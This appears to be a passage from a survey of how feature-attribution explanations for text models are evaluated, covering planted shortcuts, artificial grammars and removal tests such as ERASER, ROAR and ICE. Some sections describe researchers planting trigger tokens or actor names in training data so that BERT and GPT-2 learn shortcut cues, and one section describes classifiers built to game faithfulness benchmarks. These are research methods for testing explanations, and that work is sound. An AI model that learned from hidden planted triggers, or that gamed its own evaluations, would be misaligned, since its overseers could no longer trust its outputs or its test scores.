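Planting a cue does not guarantee that the model will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a model can ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly if the original features also predict it. The paper therefore reassigns labels so that the original features lose their predictive value, and the copies made by Bastings and colleagues have the same property. Bastings and colleagues also tested models on new texts that all contained a shortcut. BERT models trained with the shortcuts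 labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly. The rest of the text was therefore no help, so the models trained with the shortcuts must have used the planted tokens.

The score is the share of planted tokens among an attribution's top one or two tokens, depending on the length of the shortcut. These are the results for short film reviews, with one version of each method:

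| Method | BERT: one token (%) | BERT: token in context (%) | BERT: ordered pair (%) | LSTM: one token (%) | LSTM: token in context (%) | LSTM: ordered pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| Gradient × input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 58 | 71 | 100 | 87 | 71 |
| LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 | 100 | 84 | 85 |

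The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, while gradient × input missed a single decisive token 71% of the time. Gradient × input did much better for the LSTM. Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced the score from at least 99% to between 41% and 45%. Integrated gradients found 71% of BERT's ordered pairs with the mask token as the baseline, but only 14% with the padding token. All these figures come from one training run per model.

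The checks are most convincing for single tokens. In the ordered pair, the first token alone is enough to predict the label, and every text in the final test contains both tokens. A network that used only the first token would therefore pass the accuracy check, and an attribution that described it correctly would score 50%. Bastings and colleagues made such a network less likely by inserting lone tokens into some training texts without changing the labels, but the two accuracy checks can't rule it out.

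An invented token that always determines the label is also an extreme case. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) tested a more natural shortcut by inserting the names of real actors into the film reviews used to train GPT-2. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When the names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, adding the name from the negative reviews to positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the name associated with the opposite label.

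To find out how the name affected the label, they gave the model a review with a neutral name and copied in the internal values that the bad actor's name had produced in the first feedforward block and a few late attention heads. Copying only these values lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the bad actor's name itself. This is direct evidence of how the model uses the cue. But at the 0.3% level the model still labelled most of the altered positive reviews correctly, so the review text clearly mattered too. No one can therefore say that the name should rank first, whereas Bastings and colleagues could say this of their tokens.

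### Formal grammars

A score per word can't show that two words matter only together, as brackets do. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested methods that score pairs of tokens. They trained small networks to tell valid strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones. In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. Their networks reached 100% accuracy, which they argue is possible only by using the rules of the language. They measured success by the average relative rank:

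$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{(i,j) \in I} \frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N - 1}$$

Here $I$ contains the pairs that the grammar links, $N$ is the length of the string, and $R(\Gamma_i)_j$ is the rank of the pair's score among all the scores for token $i$, from 0 (lowest) to $N - 1$ (highest). A perfect method scores 1, and assigning scores at random gives about 0.5 on average.

The table shows the results for nested brackets of two types in an LSTM. Jumelet and Zuidema report similar results for transformers. The columns differ in what replaces a token when the method removes it. The last column is for RoBERTa, which was trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, with results scored against dependency trees.

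| Method | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: sampled to fit the rest | RoBERTa: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both tokens | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | | 0.58 |

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's joint effect over many combinations of the other tokens, and integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice. For bracket strings, the choice of what to replace tokens with affected the results more than the choice of method. Swapping "(" for "[" worked perfectly because it preserves the string's structure, but English has no equivalent swap. Replacing tokens with zeros worked poorly for brackets but was one of the best options for RoBERTa.

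Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. Either results on artificial languages do not predict results on English, or RoBERTa uses dependency links less than they assumed. They argue that it would be premature to dismiss small artificial tasks, and that researchers should look for which properties of a task determine whether its results generalise.

Perfect accuracy is also limited evidence that the network learned the general rule. The strings had at most 20 symbols, and Wen and colleagues' bracket experiments showed that a network can do well on short strings without learning the rule.

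In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) removed this doubt by setting every weight of four LSTMs by hand, so each network's strategy was known before the test. All five attribution methods in the study still produced wrong heat maps. However, nobody uses hand-built LSTMs for real tasks, and trained networks may behave differently.

### One decisive example in a prompt

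Large language models can pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, which allows a different kind of known answer. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which all the examples but one fit two rules. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the length. A further example in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two letters, so "i" should become "iii". An attribution passes if it ranks the "vvv" example first, or among the top two in a more lenient version.

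They fine-tuned six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families to solve each task, and discarded wrong answers. Leave-one-out did best, which was almost guaranteed because the rule can't be determined without the decisive example. The length of the gradient often beat integrated gradients and attention weights, but no method worked reliably across tasks and models. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt.

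Ye and colleagues also asked the models which example had been the most informative, and larger models did this better. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests such statements by adding a piece of information that points to a particular answer and measuring whether it influenced the model. The model then lists what it relied on. Leaving out something that influenced it counts as an omission, and listing something that didn't counts as a false attribution.

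### Models with nothing to find

The opposite approach is to give the model no cue and see what the attribution methods highlight. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, its 2024 redesign, on 20-token strings with random labels. Some strings consisted of "table", "the" and full stops, some of full stops and commas, and others of 18 different punctuation marks. There was nothing to learn, and the models did no better than chance on new strings. Over many strings, the highest attribution score should therefore fall on each position, and on each kind of token, equally often.

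Across ten training runs, Kamp and colleagues measured how far the six methods they tested departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1.

| Bias and type of string | BERT, plain gradient | BERT, average of six methods | ModernBERT, plain gradient | ModernBERT, average of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, words and full stops | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Position, full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
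| Position, punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Token, words and full stops | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Token, full stops and commas | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Token, punctuation marks | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in most cases. In ModernBERT, it heavily favoured the start of strings of full stops and commas. ModernBERT generally showed less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

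The test's weak point is its assumption that a model without a cue treats all positions alike. Training on random labels still changes a model's weights, and its output may come to depend mostly on the first token. A gradient that highlights the first token would then be correct. Kamp and colleagues reply that a bias in the model alone would show up equally in every method, but the methods differed on the same trained models. This is good evidence that the model is not the only source of the bias. However, the methods also measure different things, so we can't tell from the size of their disagreement how much of it is error.

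They followed up with texts made from real sentences. Each text joined three sentences that all state a cause, or three that don't, and each set of three appeared in all six orders. Each sentence therefore appeared equally often in each position, so the order gave no clue to the label. The models now classified almost every text correctly, and the bias was much smaller. Attributions for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence. For ModernBERT on causal texts, a version of SHAP had a bias of 0.11 and LIME had a bias of 0.01.

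### Do the rankings agree?

The studies agree most clearly that gradient × input does poorly in transformers. It was close to random in Arras and colleagues' agreement test on GPT-2 and Llama 3, and it found only 29% to 59% of the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT. In Ding and Koehn's transformer it passed 55% to 78% of cases, where guessing would pass about half. SmoothGrad, which averages it over noisy copies of the input, raised the pass rate to between 84% and 99%, so the gradients contain the necessary information.

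Gradient length does not rank consistently against other methods. It was the worst method in most of Poerner and colleagues' tests on recurrent networks, nearly perfect on planted tokens in BERT, and close to random on agreement in Llama 3. But Ye and colleagues found it among the better methods in Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They added up scores over whole examples and had trained the models on the task, so their results don't directly contradict those for Llama 3. Gradient length could also score highly in BERT despite the position bias that Kamp and colleagues found, because a decisive token may produce a gradient large enough to outweigh that bias.

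How well a method performs also depends on the kind of cue. LIME found planted tokens well in both BERT and the LSTM, but LIMSSE, a related method, failed when the cue was a distant subject. LRP did well on agreement in recurrent networks, and in most transformers at least one variant of it did well, but Bastings and colleagues did not include it in their shortcut tests. A developer who suspects that a model relies on actors' names would therefore learn little from a ranking of methods based on grammar tests. Planting a few names in a copy of the training data and retraining the same kind of model would be a more relevant test.

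## What happens when the highlighted words are removed?

Researchers can test an explanation of any model on any text by deleting all the words that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction shifts. Planting words, by contrast, gives a known answer only for a model trained for the purpose. Leave-one-out also deletes words, but it does so one at a time, and to produce an explanation rather than test an existing one.

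### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined the two scores that most later work uses:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $r$ is the rationale. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of $\hat y$ falls when $r$ is removed from $x$, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only $r$ is kept, so a low value is good, even though the name suggests the opposite.

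Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. With invented probabilities for the shortened texts, three possible rationales score as follows:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| The | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| acting, superb | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

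The two-word rationale scores better than "superb" on both measures because it is longer, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results.

An explanation can also do well on one score and badly on the other when words are redundant. In "superb, wonderful acting", "superb" alone can have good sufficiency but a comprehensiveness near zero.

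These are some of the averages that DeYoung and colleagues reported for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM:

| Source of the ranking | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Entailment, comprehensiveness | Entailment, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
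| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The last row matters most. On entailment, attention scores 0.105 for comprehensiveness, barely above random words, and does worse than random words on sufficiency. LIME does best, but it has an advantage because it learns from altered copies of the text, and the test also alters the text.

### Damaged text

In any test that deletes words, the probability may fall because an informative word is missing or because the remaining fragment, such as "The acting is", is unlike the complete reviews in the training data.

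Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this usual version of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in prediction. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and this change may not.

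One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token and compares the two outputs. The mask token never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and the random seed. Every importance score therefore depends on them too.

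The way researchers remove a word also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from texts in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy, using ten separately trained copies of each model. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked all attention to them. On film review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced the same tokens with vectors of zeros instead. Two papers can therefore report different comprehensiveness for the same rationales only because they removed words differently.

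The scores depend heavily on how a classifier behaves on altered texts, which users never see. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed this by deliberately adding a step to classifiers that detects whether a text is complete or altered and adjusts the output accordingly. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random tokens from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.2. The trick works only because altered texts are so easy to tell from normal ones.

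### Training on incomplete text

If the problem is that text fragments are unfamiliar to the model, a developer can include them in training. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. The resulting models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on complete texts but gained up to 22.9 points on incomplete ones. For these models, the choice of replacement for the removed tokens hardly mattered.

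The new training also changed how explanations scored. One simple method tries up to about 1,000 random rationales for a text and keeps the one with the best score. On yes/no questions about passages, its comprehensiveness was 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 in the newly trained ones. Much of the higher figure came from the ordinary models' erratic response to fragments, which made it easy to find words whose removal would reduce the probability to zero.

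Even the ranking of methods can change. On entailment, Anchors, which searches for words that keep the prediction stable, had better sufficiency than LIME in ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0) but worse in the newly trained ones (31.0 against 27.1). This remedy suits developers who can train their model this way from the start, but not someone who has to explain an existing model.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced an older remedy, "remove and retrain" (ROAR), which removes the words before training. Researchers delete the top-ranked inputs from every example in the dataset and train a new model on what is left. If the new model does worse than one trained after random deletions, the top-ranked inputs held useful information. If it does just as well, either the ranking was poor or the remaining inputs contained the same information.

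Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate the second possibility with "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" is the right choice, but accuracy stays high because "liked" still reveals the sentiment. They therefore recalculated the importance scores with the new model after each round of masking, which should make "liked" the next word masked. In hospital records of diabetes, gradients did better than random masking only with this change.

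No explanation method was consistently the best across eight datasets and two models, an LSTM and RoBERTa. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth it. Madsen and colleagues expected the test to be hard to apply to large language models, because it requires retraining the model for every method and every step.

Retraining also means testing a new model instead of the original. If the new model does badly without "great", then "great" helps to predict the label in this dataset, but the original model might have relied on something else. The gaps can also reveal the label. If an explanation tends to mark one word in negative reviews and three in positive ones, the new model can predict the label by counting masks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a bias towards blurry attributions.

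Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this leak by fine-tuning a copy of the model on texts with random gaps, which have nothing to do with any explanation. One copy serves to test every method. They then remove a random part of the rationale, and never more than the copy has seen missing. The share of the rationale that they remove is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

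where $\alpha_0$ is the share the researcher would like to remove, $\beta$ the largest share of a text removed in fine-tuning, $n$ the length of the text and $s$ the length of the rationale. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, the rationale has 10 and the researcher wants to remove half of it. If the fine-tuning removed at most 10% of any text, the limit is two tokens, so $\alpha$ is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

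Zheng and colleagues checked the removal tests by adding increasing amounts of random noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct order of quality in advance. Removing the top-ranked inputs should reduce accuracy less as the noise increases, so the ideal correlation between noise and accuracy drop is −1. For one explanation method on a set of small photographs, the correlation was +0.81 for plain removal and +0.99 for ROAR, which ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse order. F-Fidelity reached −0.60.

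On film review sentences, however, plain removal already ranked the explanations perfectly. The experiment is strong evidence that damaged inputs distort removal tests on images, but it gives little reason to think they distort tests on short texts. The test is coarse, though, because the explanations differed in steps of 20% noise, and two real explanation methods may differ by much less.

### Soft masking and unequal retention

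Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, partly remove every word instead of completely removing a few. They set random entries of each word's vector to zero, and the word's attribution score determines how many. In their version of comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its entries and a word with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. In their version of sufficiency, the same words keep about 90% and 10%. This uses all the scores, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how many words count as the rationale.

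They judged the new scores by how often a real attribution beat random numbers. With BERT and two similar models, this happened in 52.9% of cases for soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft scores did better, but their results are still low, since a coin toss would give 50%. The comparison also assumes that real attributions are better than random ones, which is what a researcher wants to find out.

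Soft scores have since spread to large language models. *Noiser* (2025), for example, uses the sum of the two as its final measure of faithfulness. A variant for models that generate text keeps or blanks out whole word vectors at random, with the attribution score as the probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this variant favours methods that give high scores to everything. The expected share of words that survive the sufficiency test is just the average score:

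$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ the score of word $i$. A method with a higher average keeps more of the text when the test calls for keeping, and removes more when it calls for removing. It can do better on both tests without ranking the words any better.

The table shows how large the problem is for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. This version of sufficiency measures how much of the original output remains, so higher scores are better. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method.

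| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers beat every established method here because they kept at least four times as many words.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

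$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose two methods score "The acting is superb" as follows, and the target is 0.45:

| Word | Method A | Method B | Method A with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| acting | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| is | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| superb | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Methods A and B rank the words identically, but the uncorrected test would keep 29% of the text for A and 45% for B. After the correction, both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the scores as the area under the curve.

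With the correction, random numbers had the lowest average sufficiency in both Llama and Mistral, as they should. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random numbers still did better than three of the eight methods in one model and two in the other. Most methods beat random numbers only when the test kept more than half of the text.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness in both models. In one of them, this result depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions, where all the scores are between about 1.6 and 2.4. Scores on the other four datasets are below 0.9. Without the yes/no dataset, attention and value zeroing average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. The case for controlling how much text remains doesn't depend on which method scores highest.

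Blanking out a word removes its content and also changes where the model attends, and either change can shift the output. Huang and Chan therefore offer a second version of the test that holds the attention weights at their original values, so that any shift comes mainly from losing the word's content.

### Fifty random sets of words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model as it is and change the comparison. They keep the top-ranked 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and ask whether the prediction survives better than it does with random tokens. Their measure is normalised score retention:

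$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_o^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the prediction for the full text, $s(x_o^r)$ its score when only the rationale is intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ its score for an empty text. A value of 1 means the rationale preserves the full text's score, and 0 means it does no better than an empty text.

The subscript $o$ indicates how the other tokens are altered. Deletion removes them. Infill keeps the text the same length by replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that suggest a label.

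In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. The highlighted words, called the rationale, are "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of positive | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Score retention | (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 | (0.61 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.39 |
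| Random sets beaten, out of 50 | 46 (92%) | 34 (68%) |

The bottom row contains the actual test. Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets with as many tokens as the rationale, alter the text in the same way around each set, and count how many the rationale beats. If any text of two words would push the probability down to 0.72, the random sets will show it. They call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55 to 60% weakly faithful, 50 to 55% near-random, and anything lower "anti-faithful". (Their example labels the 68% "weakly faithful", which does not fit this scale.)

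A win rate for one text is weaker evidence than it looks. The p-value, which is the chance of doing this well by luck, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{51}$$

For the 92% under deletion this gives 5/51, or about 0.10, and for the 68% under infill 17/51, or 0.33. Neither would meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In a separate test of BERT on film review sentences, the words LIME chose were significantly better than random ones in 11.4% of the texts. The words chosen by attention, gradients and integrated gradients were not significantly better in any text. The main results are much more dependable because they are averages over up to 500 texts.

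### Worse than random

The main experiment tested seven decoder models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. It used four types of text (film review sentences, full film reviews, entailment pairs and news items) and two explanation methods (attention and gradients), giving 56 combinations of model, text type and method.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50%, so the highlighted tokens preserved the prediction less well than random ones. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. In several film review sentences, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" highest and left out adjectives such as "gorgeous", and every random set of tokens preserved the prediction better.

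The figure of 18 needs some care, because half of these win rates lie between 45% and 50%, and even a random explanation would average slightly under 50%, since ties count as losses. The clearest failure is gradients in GPT-2 on entailment, with a win rate of 29.5%. But GPT-2 got only about a third of such questions right in tests with three different prompts, no better than guessing among three labels, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

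The attention scores are averaged over all layers and heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed that such an average can hide the few heads whose attention predicts the effect of removal. A low win rate for this average therefore isn't evidence against attention weights in general.

### When the method of removal decides the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infill in the 28 combinations that used attention. In five of them, switching between the two methods moved the win rate across their 55% threshold. Their published win rates give three crossings at a threshold of 50% and six at 60%.

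The largest gap was in Llama 3.2 on entailment:

| Explanation of Llama 3.2 | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

The two explanations look equally good under deletion, but attention looks worse than random under infill. The 44-point gap is exceptional, since the median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points. On full film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rates. Keeping a fifth of a long review leaves disconnected words, and Basu and Chakraborty suspect that this damages the input more than filling the gaps does.

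Infill can also produce unnatural text, since "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more like a normal review than "gorgeous seductive". The replacement words can also indicate a label. Basu and Chakraborty found such words in 3.7% of 490 texts, although these texts did not have significantly different win rates.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt and the length of the rationale. On film review sentences, the win rate of attention in GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across prompt wordings. On German texts, the same model's win rate rose from 47.2% when the rationale was a tenth of the text to 66.6% when it was half.

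### Win rates and human rationales

The entailment dataset includes words that people marked as the reasons for each label. Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap (intersection over union) between these words and the top-ranked tokens, then correlated this overlap with the win rate across texts. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, with both attention and gradients.

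With about 400 texts per model, the experiment would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a very weak link remains possible. Win rates for single texts are also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Still, on this task there is no sign that explanations which match human judgement better are more faithful, so researchers interested in both properties need to measure them separately.

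### Comparison with ERASER-style scores

Basu and Chakraborty also asked how often a raw comprehensiveness score would lead to a different conclusion from a win rate. For this they removed steps of written reasoning instead of words, and measured the effect on the answer. They tested ten large models on six tasks, with two scores for each pair of model and task, which gave 120 cases.

The verdicts disagreed in 53 cases, or 44%. In 49 of these, the ERASER-style score was positive and the win rate was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the chosen steps beat only 19% of random sets. Removing almost any steps had a large effect, so the high score is little evidence that the chosen steps mattered more than others.

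The 44% depends heavily on two cut-offs. Basu and Chakraborty counted a comprehensiveness above 0.5 as positive and required a win rate of 55%. DeYoung and colleagues set no such cut-off, and their highest average comprehensiveness for any ranking of words was 0.437, so none of their rankings would have passed the 0.5 cut-off on average. A higher cut-off for the reasoning steps would have removed some of the disagreements. One of the agreements is also narrow, since Gemini 3 passed on maths problems with a win rate of 56%.

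The random baseline also predates Basu and Chakraborty. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings for each dataset, and their table showed attention doing worse than random on entailment. Basu and Chakraborty add a test for each text, with sets of equal size and more than one way of removing the rest.

### What a removal test can establish

With these corrections, a removal test can support the claim that, for a specified method of altering the text, the highlighted words preserve more of the prediction than the same number of random words. If the researcher has fine-tuned the model on incomplete texts, this result applies only to the fine-tuned copy. Testing the unchanged model gives a result about the model people use, but the damage to the text may still partly explain that result.

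When deletion and infill give similar results, damage to the text is a less likely explanation. For Qwen on entailment, attention had a win rate of 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill, so the result can't be due to missing words or foreign words alone. But both methods leave broken English, and a model might respond to both in the same odd way.

Random words are also a weak baseline. A rationale with one decisive word and three useless ones will beat most random sets, so a high win rate doesn't show that the whole ranking is right. For "not good", the test may show that the two words matter together, but it can't show that "not" reverses "good". Basu and Chakraborty therefore describe their results as evidence about the model's behaviour, not its internal mechanism.

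A clear failure is easier to act on. If the top fifth of the words preserves the prediction less well than a random fifth under both deletion and infill, a developer should not present those words to users as the reason for the answer.

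## What shared evaluation frameworks exist, and do they agree?

In their 2022 survey, El Zini and Awad complained that researchers designed tests for single papers, so the results could not be used to compare methods. For example, Lei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each built text classifiers that explain their own decisions. Lei's team compared its explanations with passages that people had marked, while Liu's team reported BLEU scores, a classifier's performance on the explanations and a human evaluation, so the results don't show whose explanations were better. General-purpose methods had been tested even less on text. The evidence for LIME came from inspecting a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism.

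El Zini and Awad proposed a common framework of human-labelled datasets, in which each task tests a stated aspect of syntax or semantics. For instance, the data for an agreement task could have the subject of each verb marked. They described identifiability as the first building block of such a framework for transformers, but wanted its definition extended to cover syntax and semantics. A head's attention weights are identifiable if they can be uniquely recovered from its output. This is an odd place to start, because a head can have identifiable weights and still have no effect on the prediction.

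They also object to the labelled datasets in their own survey. When discussing recurrent networks, they noted that good results on annotated text can show that a model encodes some aspect of language, but do not explain the model. To explain the model, researchers also have to find where that aspect is encoded and analyse the input in terms of it.

### Five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against human labels two years earlier, at least for judging faithfulness. They gave researchers five guidelines:

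- Say whether you are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility.
- Don't ask people to judge the quality of an explanation when you want to know whether it is faithful.
- Don't score faithfulness against labels that people provide.
- Test models that are supposed to be inherently interpretable as strictly as any others.
- Don't treat better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness.

The third guideline conflicts directly with El Zini and Awad's proposal, though how seriously depends on the task. In a sentence testing subject-verb agreement, the subject that annotators label is also a good guess at what the model used. In a film review, however, the model could have used dozens of words that no annotator marked.

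Jacovi and Goldberg also thought researchers were using tests unproductively, because many papers presented a counterexample and concluded that some method was not faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs. A shared benchmark can instead measure how often a method fails, and on which models and tasks.

### ERASER and its human rationales

ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019, comes close to the labelled datasets that El Zini and Awad wanted. It combines seven English datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer. The datasets include film reviews, entailment pairs, yes/no questions, claims to fact-check and reports of medical trials. ERASER fixes the datasets and scores, and researchers supply the model and the explanations. Overlap with the marked text measures plausibility, while comprehensiveness and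 sufficiency measure faithfulness.

ERASER's labels don't identify which aspect of language an example depends on, however. In one entailment pair, the premise says that someone "holds a stick" and the hypothesis says that someone is "empty-handed". Annotators marked both phrases, but the labels don't show that the contradiction depends on the meaning of "empty-handed". A researcher who averages scores over the dataset can't tell whether a method handles such cases better or worse than cases of negation.

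### Five diagnostic properties

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared several explanation methods across tasks and model designs in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, because earlier studies usually varied at most two of the three. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (which processes short stretches of text) on three datasets, and measured five properties of each explanation method.

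The first property is agreement with human rationales, which Atanasova and colleagues measured by average precision. Suppose people marked "acting" and "superb" in "The acting is superb", and an explanation ranks the words superb, The, acting, is. The marked words appear at ranks 1 and 3. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so average precision is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. Unlike overlap scores, average precision needs no cut-off. Atanasova and colleagues present agreement with human rationales as a sign of how easy an explanation is to understand, not as evidence that it is faithful.

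The three datasets are not equally hard:

| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Average tokens marked | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment pairs | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 7% |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 49% |

A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of marked tokens, so a score of 0.5 would be excellent on film reviews but no better than chance on tweets.

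The second property is faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues measured it by masking tokens in steps of 10%, from none to all, starting with the highest-ranked, and calculating the area under the curve of lost performance. The third is confidence indication. A method can score each word for every possible label, and the scores should differ more between labels when the model is confident. They therefore trained a simple regression to predict the model's confidence from these differences and measured its average error.

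The other two properties concern consistency. If two models process a text in similar ways, their explanations should be similar too. For models $M_s$ and $M_p$ with the same architecture, the score is Spearman's correlation over all texts $x_i$ between two distances:

$$\rho\Big(\big|M_s(x_i) - M_p(x_i)\big|,\; \big|\omega^{M_s}(x_i) - \omega^{M_p}(x_i)\big|\Big)$$

where $M(x_i)$ stands for the model's internal activations and $\omega^{M}(x_i)$ for the explanation. Dataset consistency applies the same idea to pairs of texts in one model. This improves on tests that treat equal predictions as a sign of equal reasoning. But it assumes that the distance between activations measures how differently two models reason, and some of that distance may have no effect on the output.

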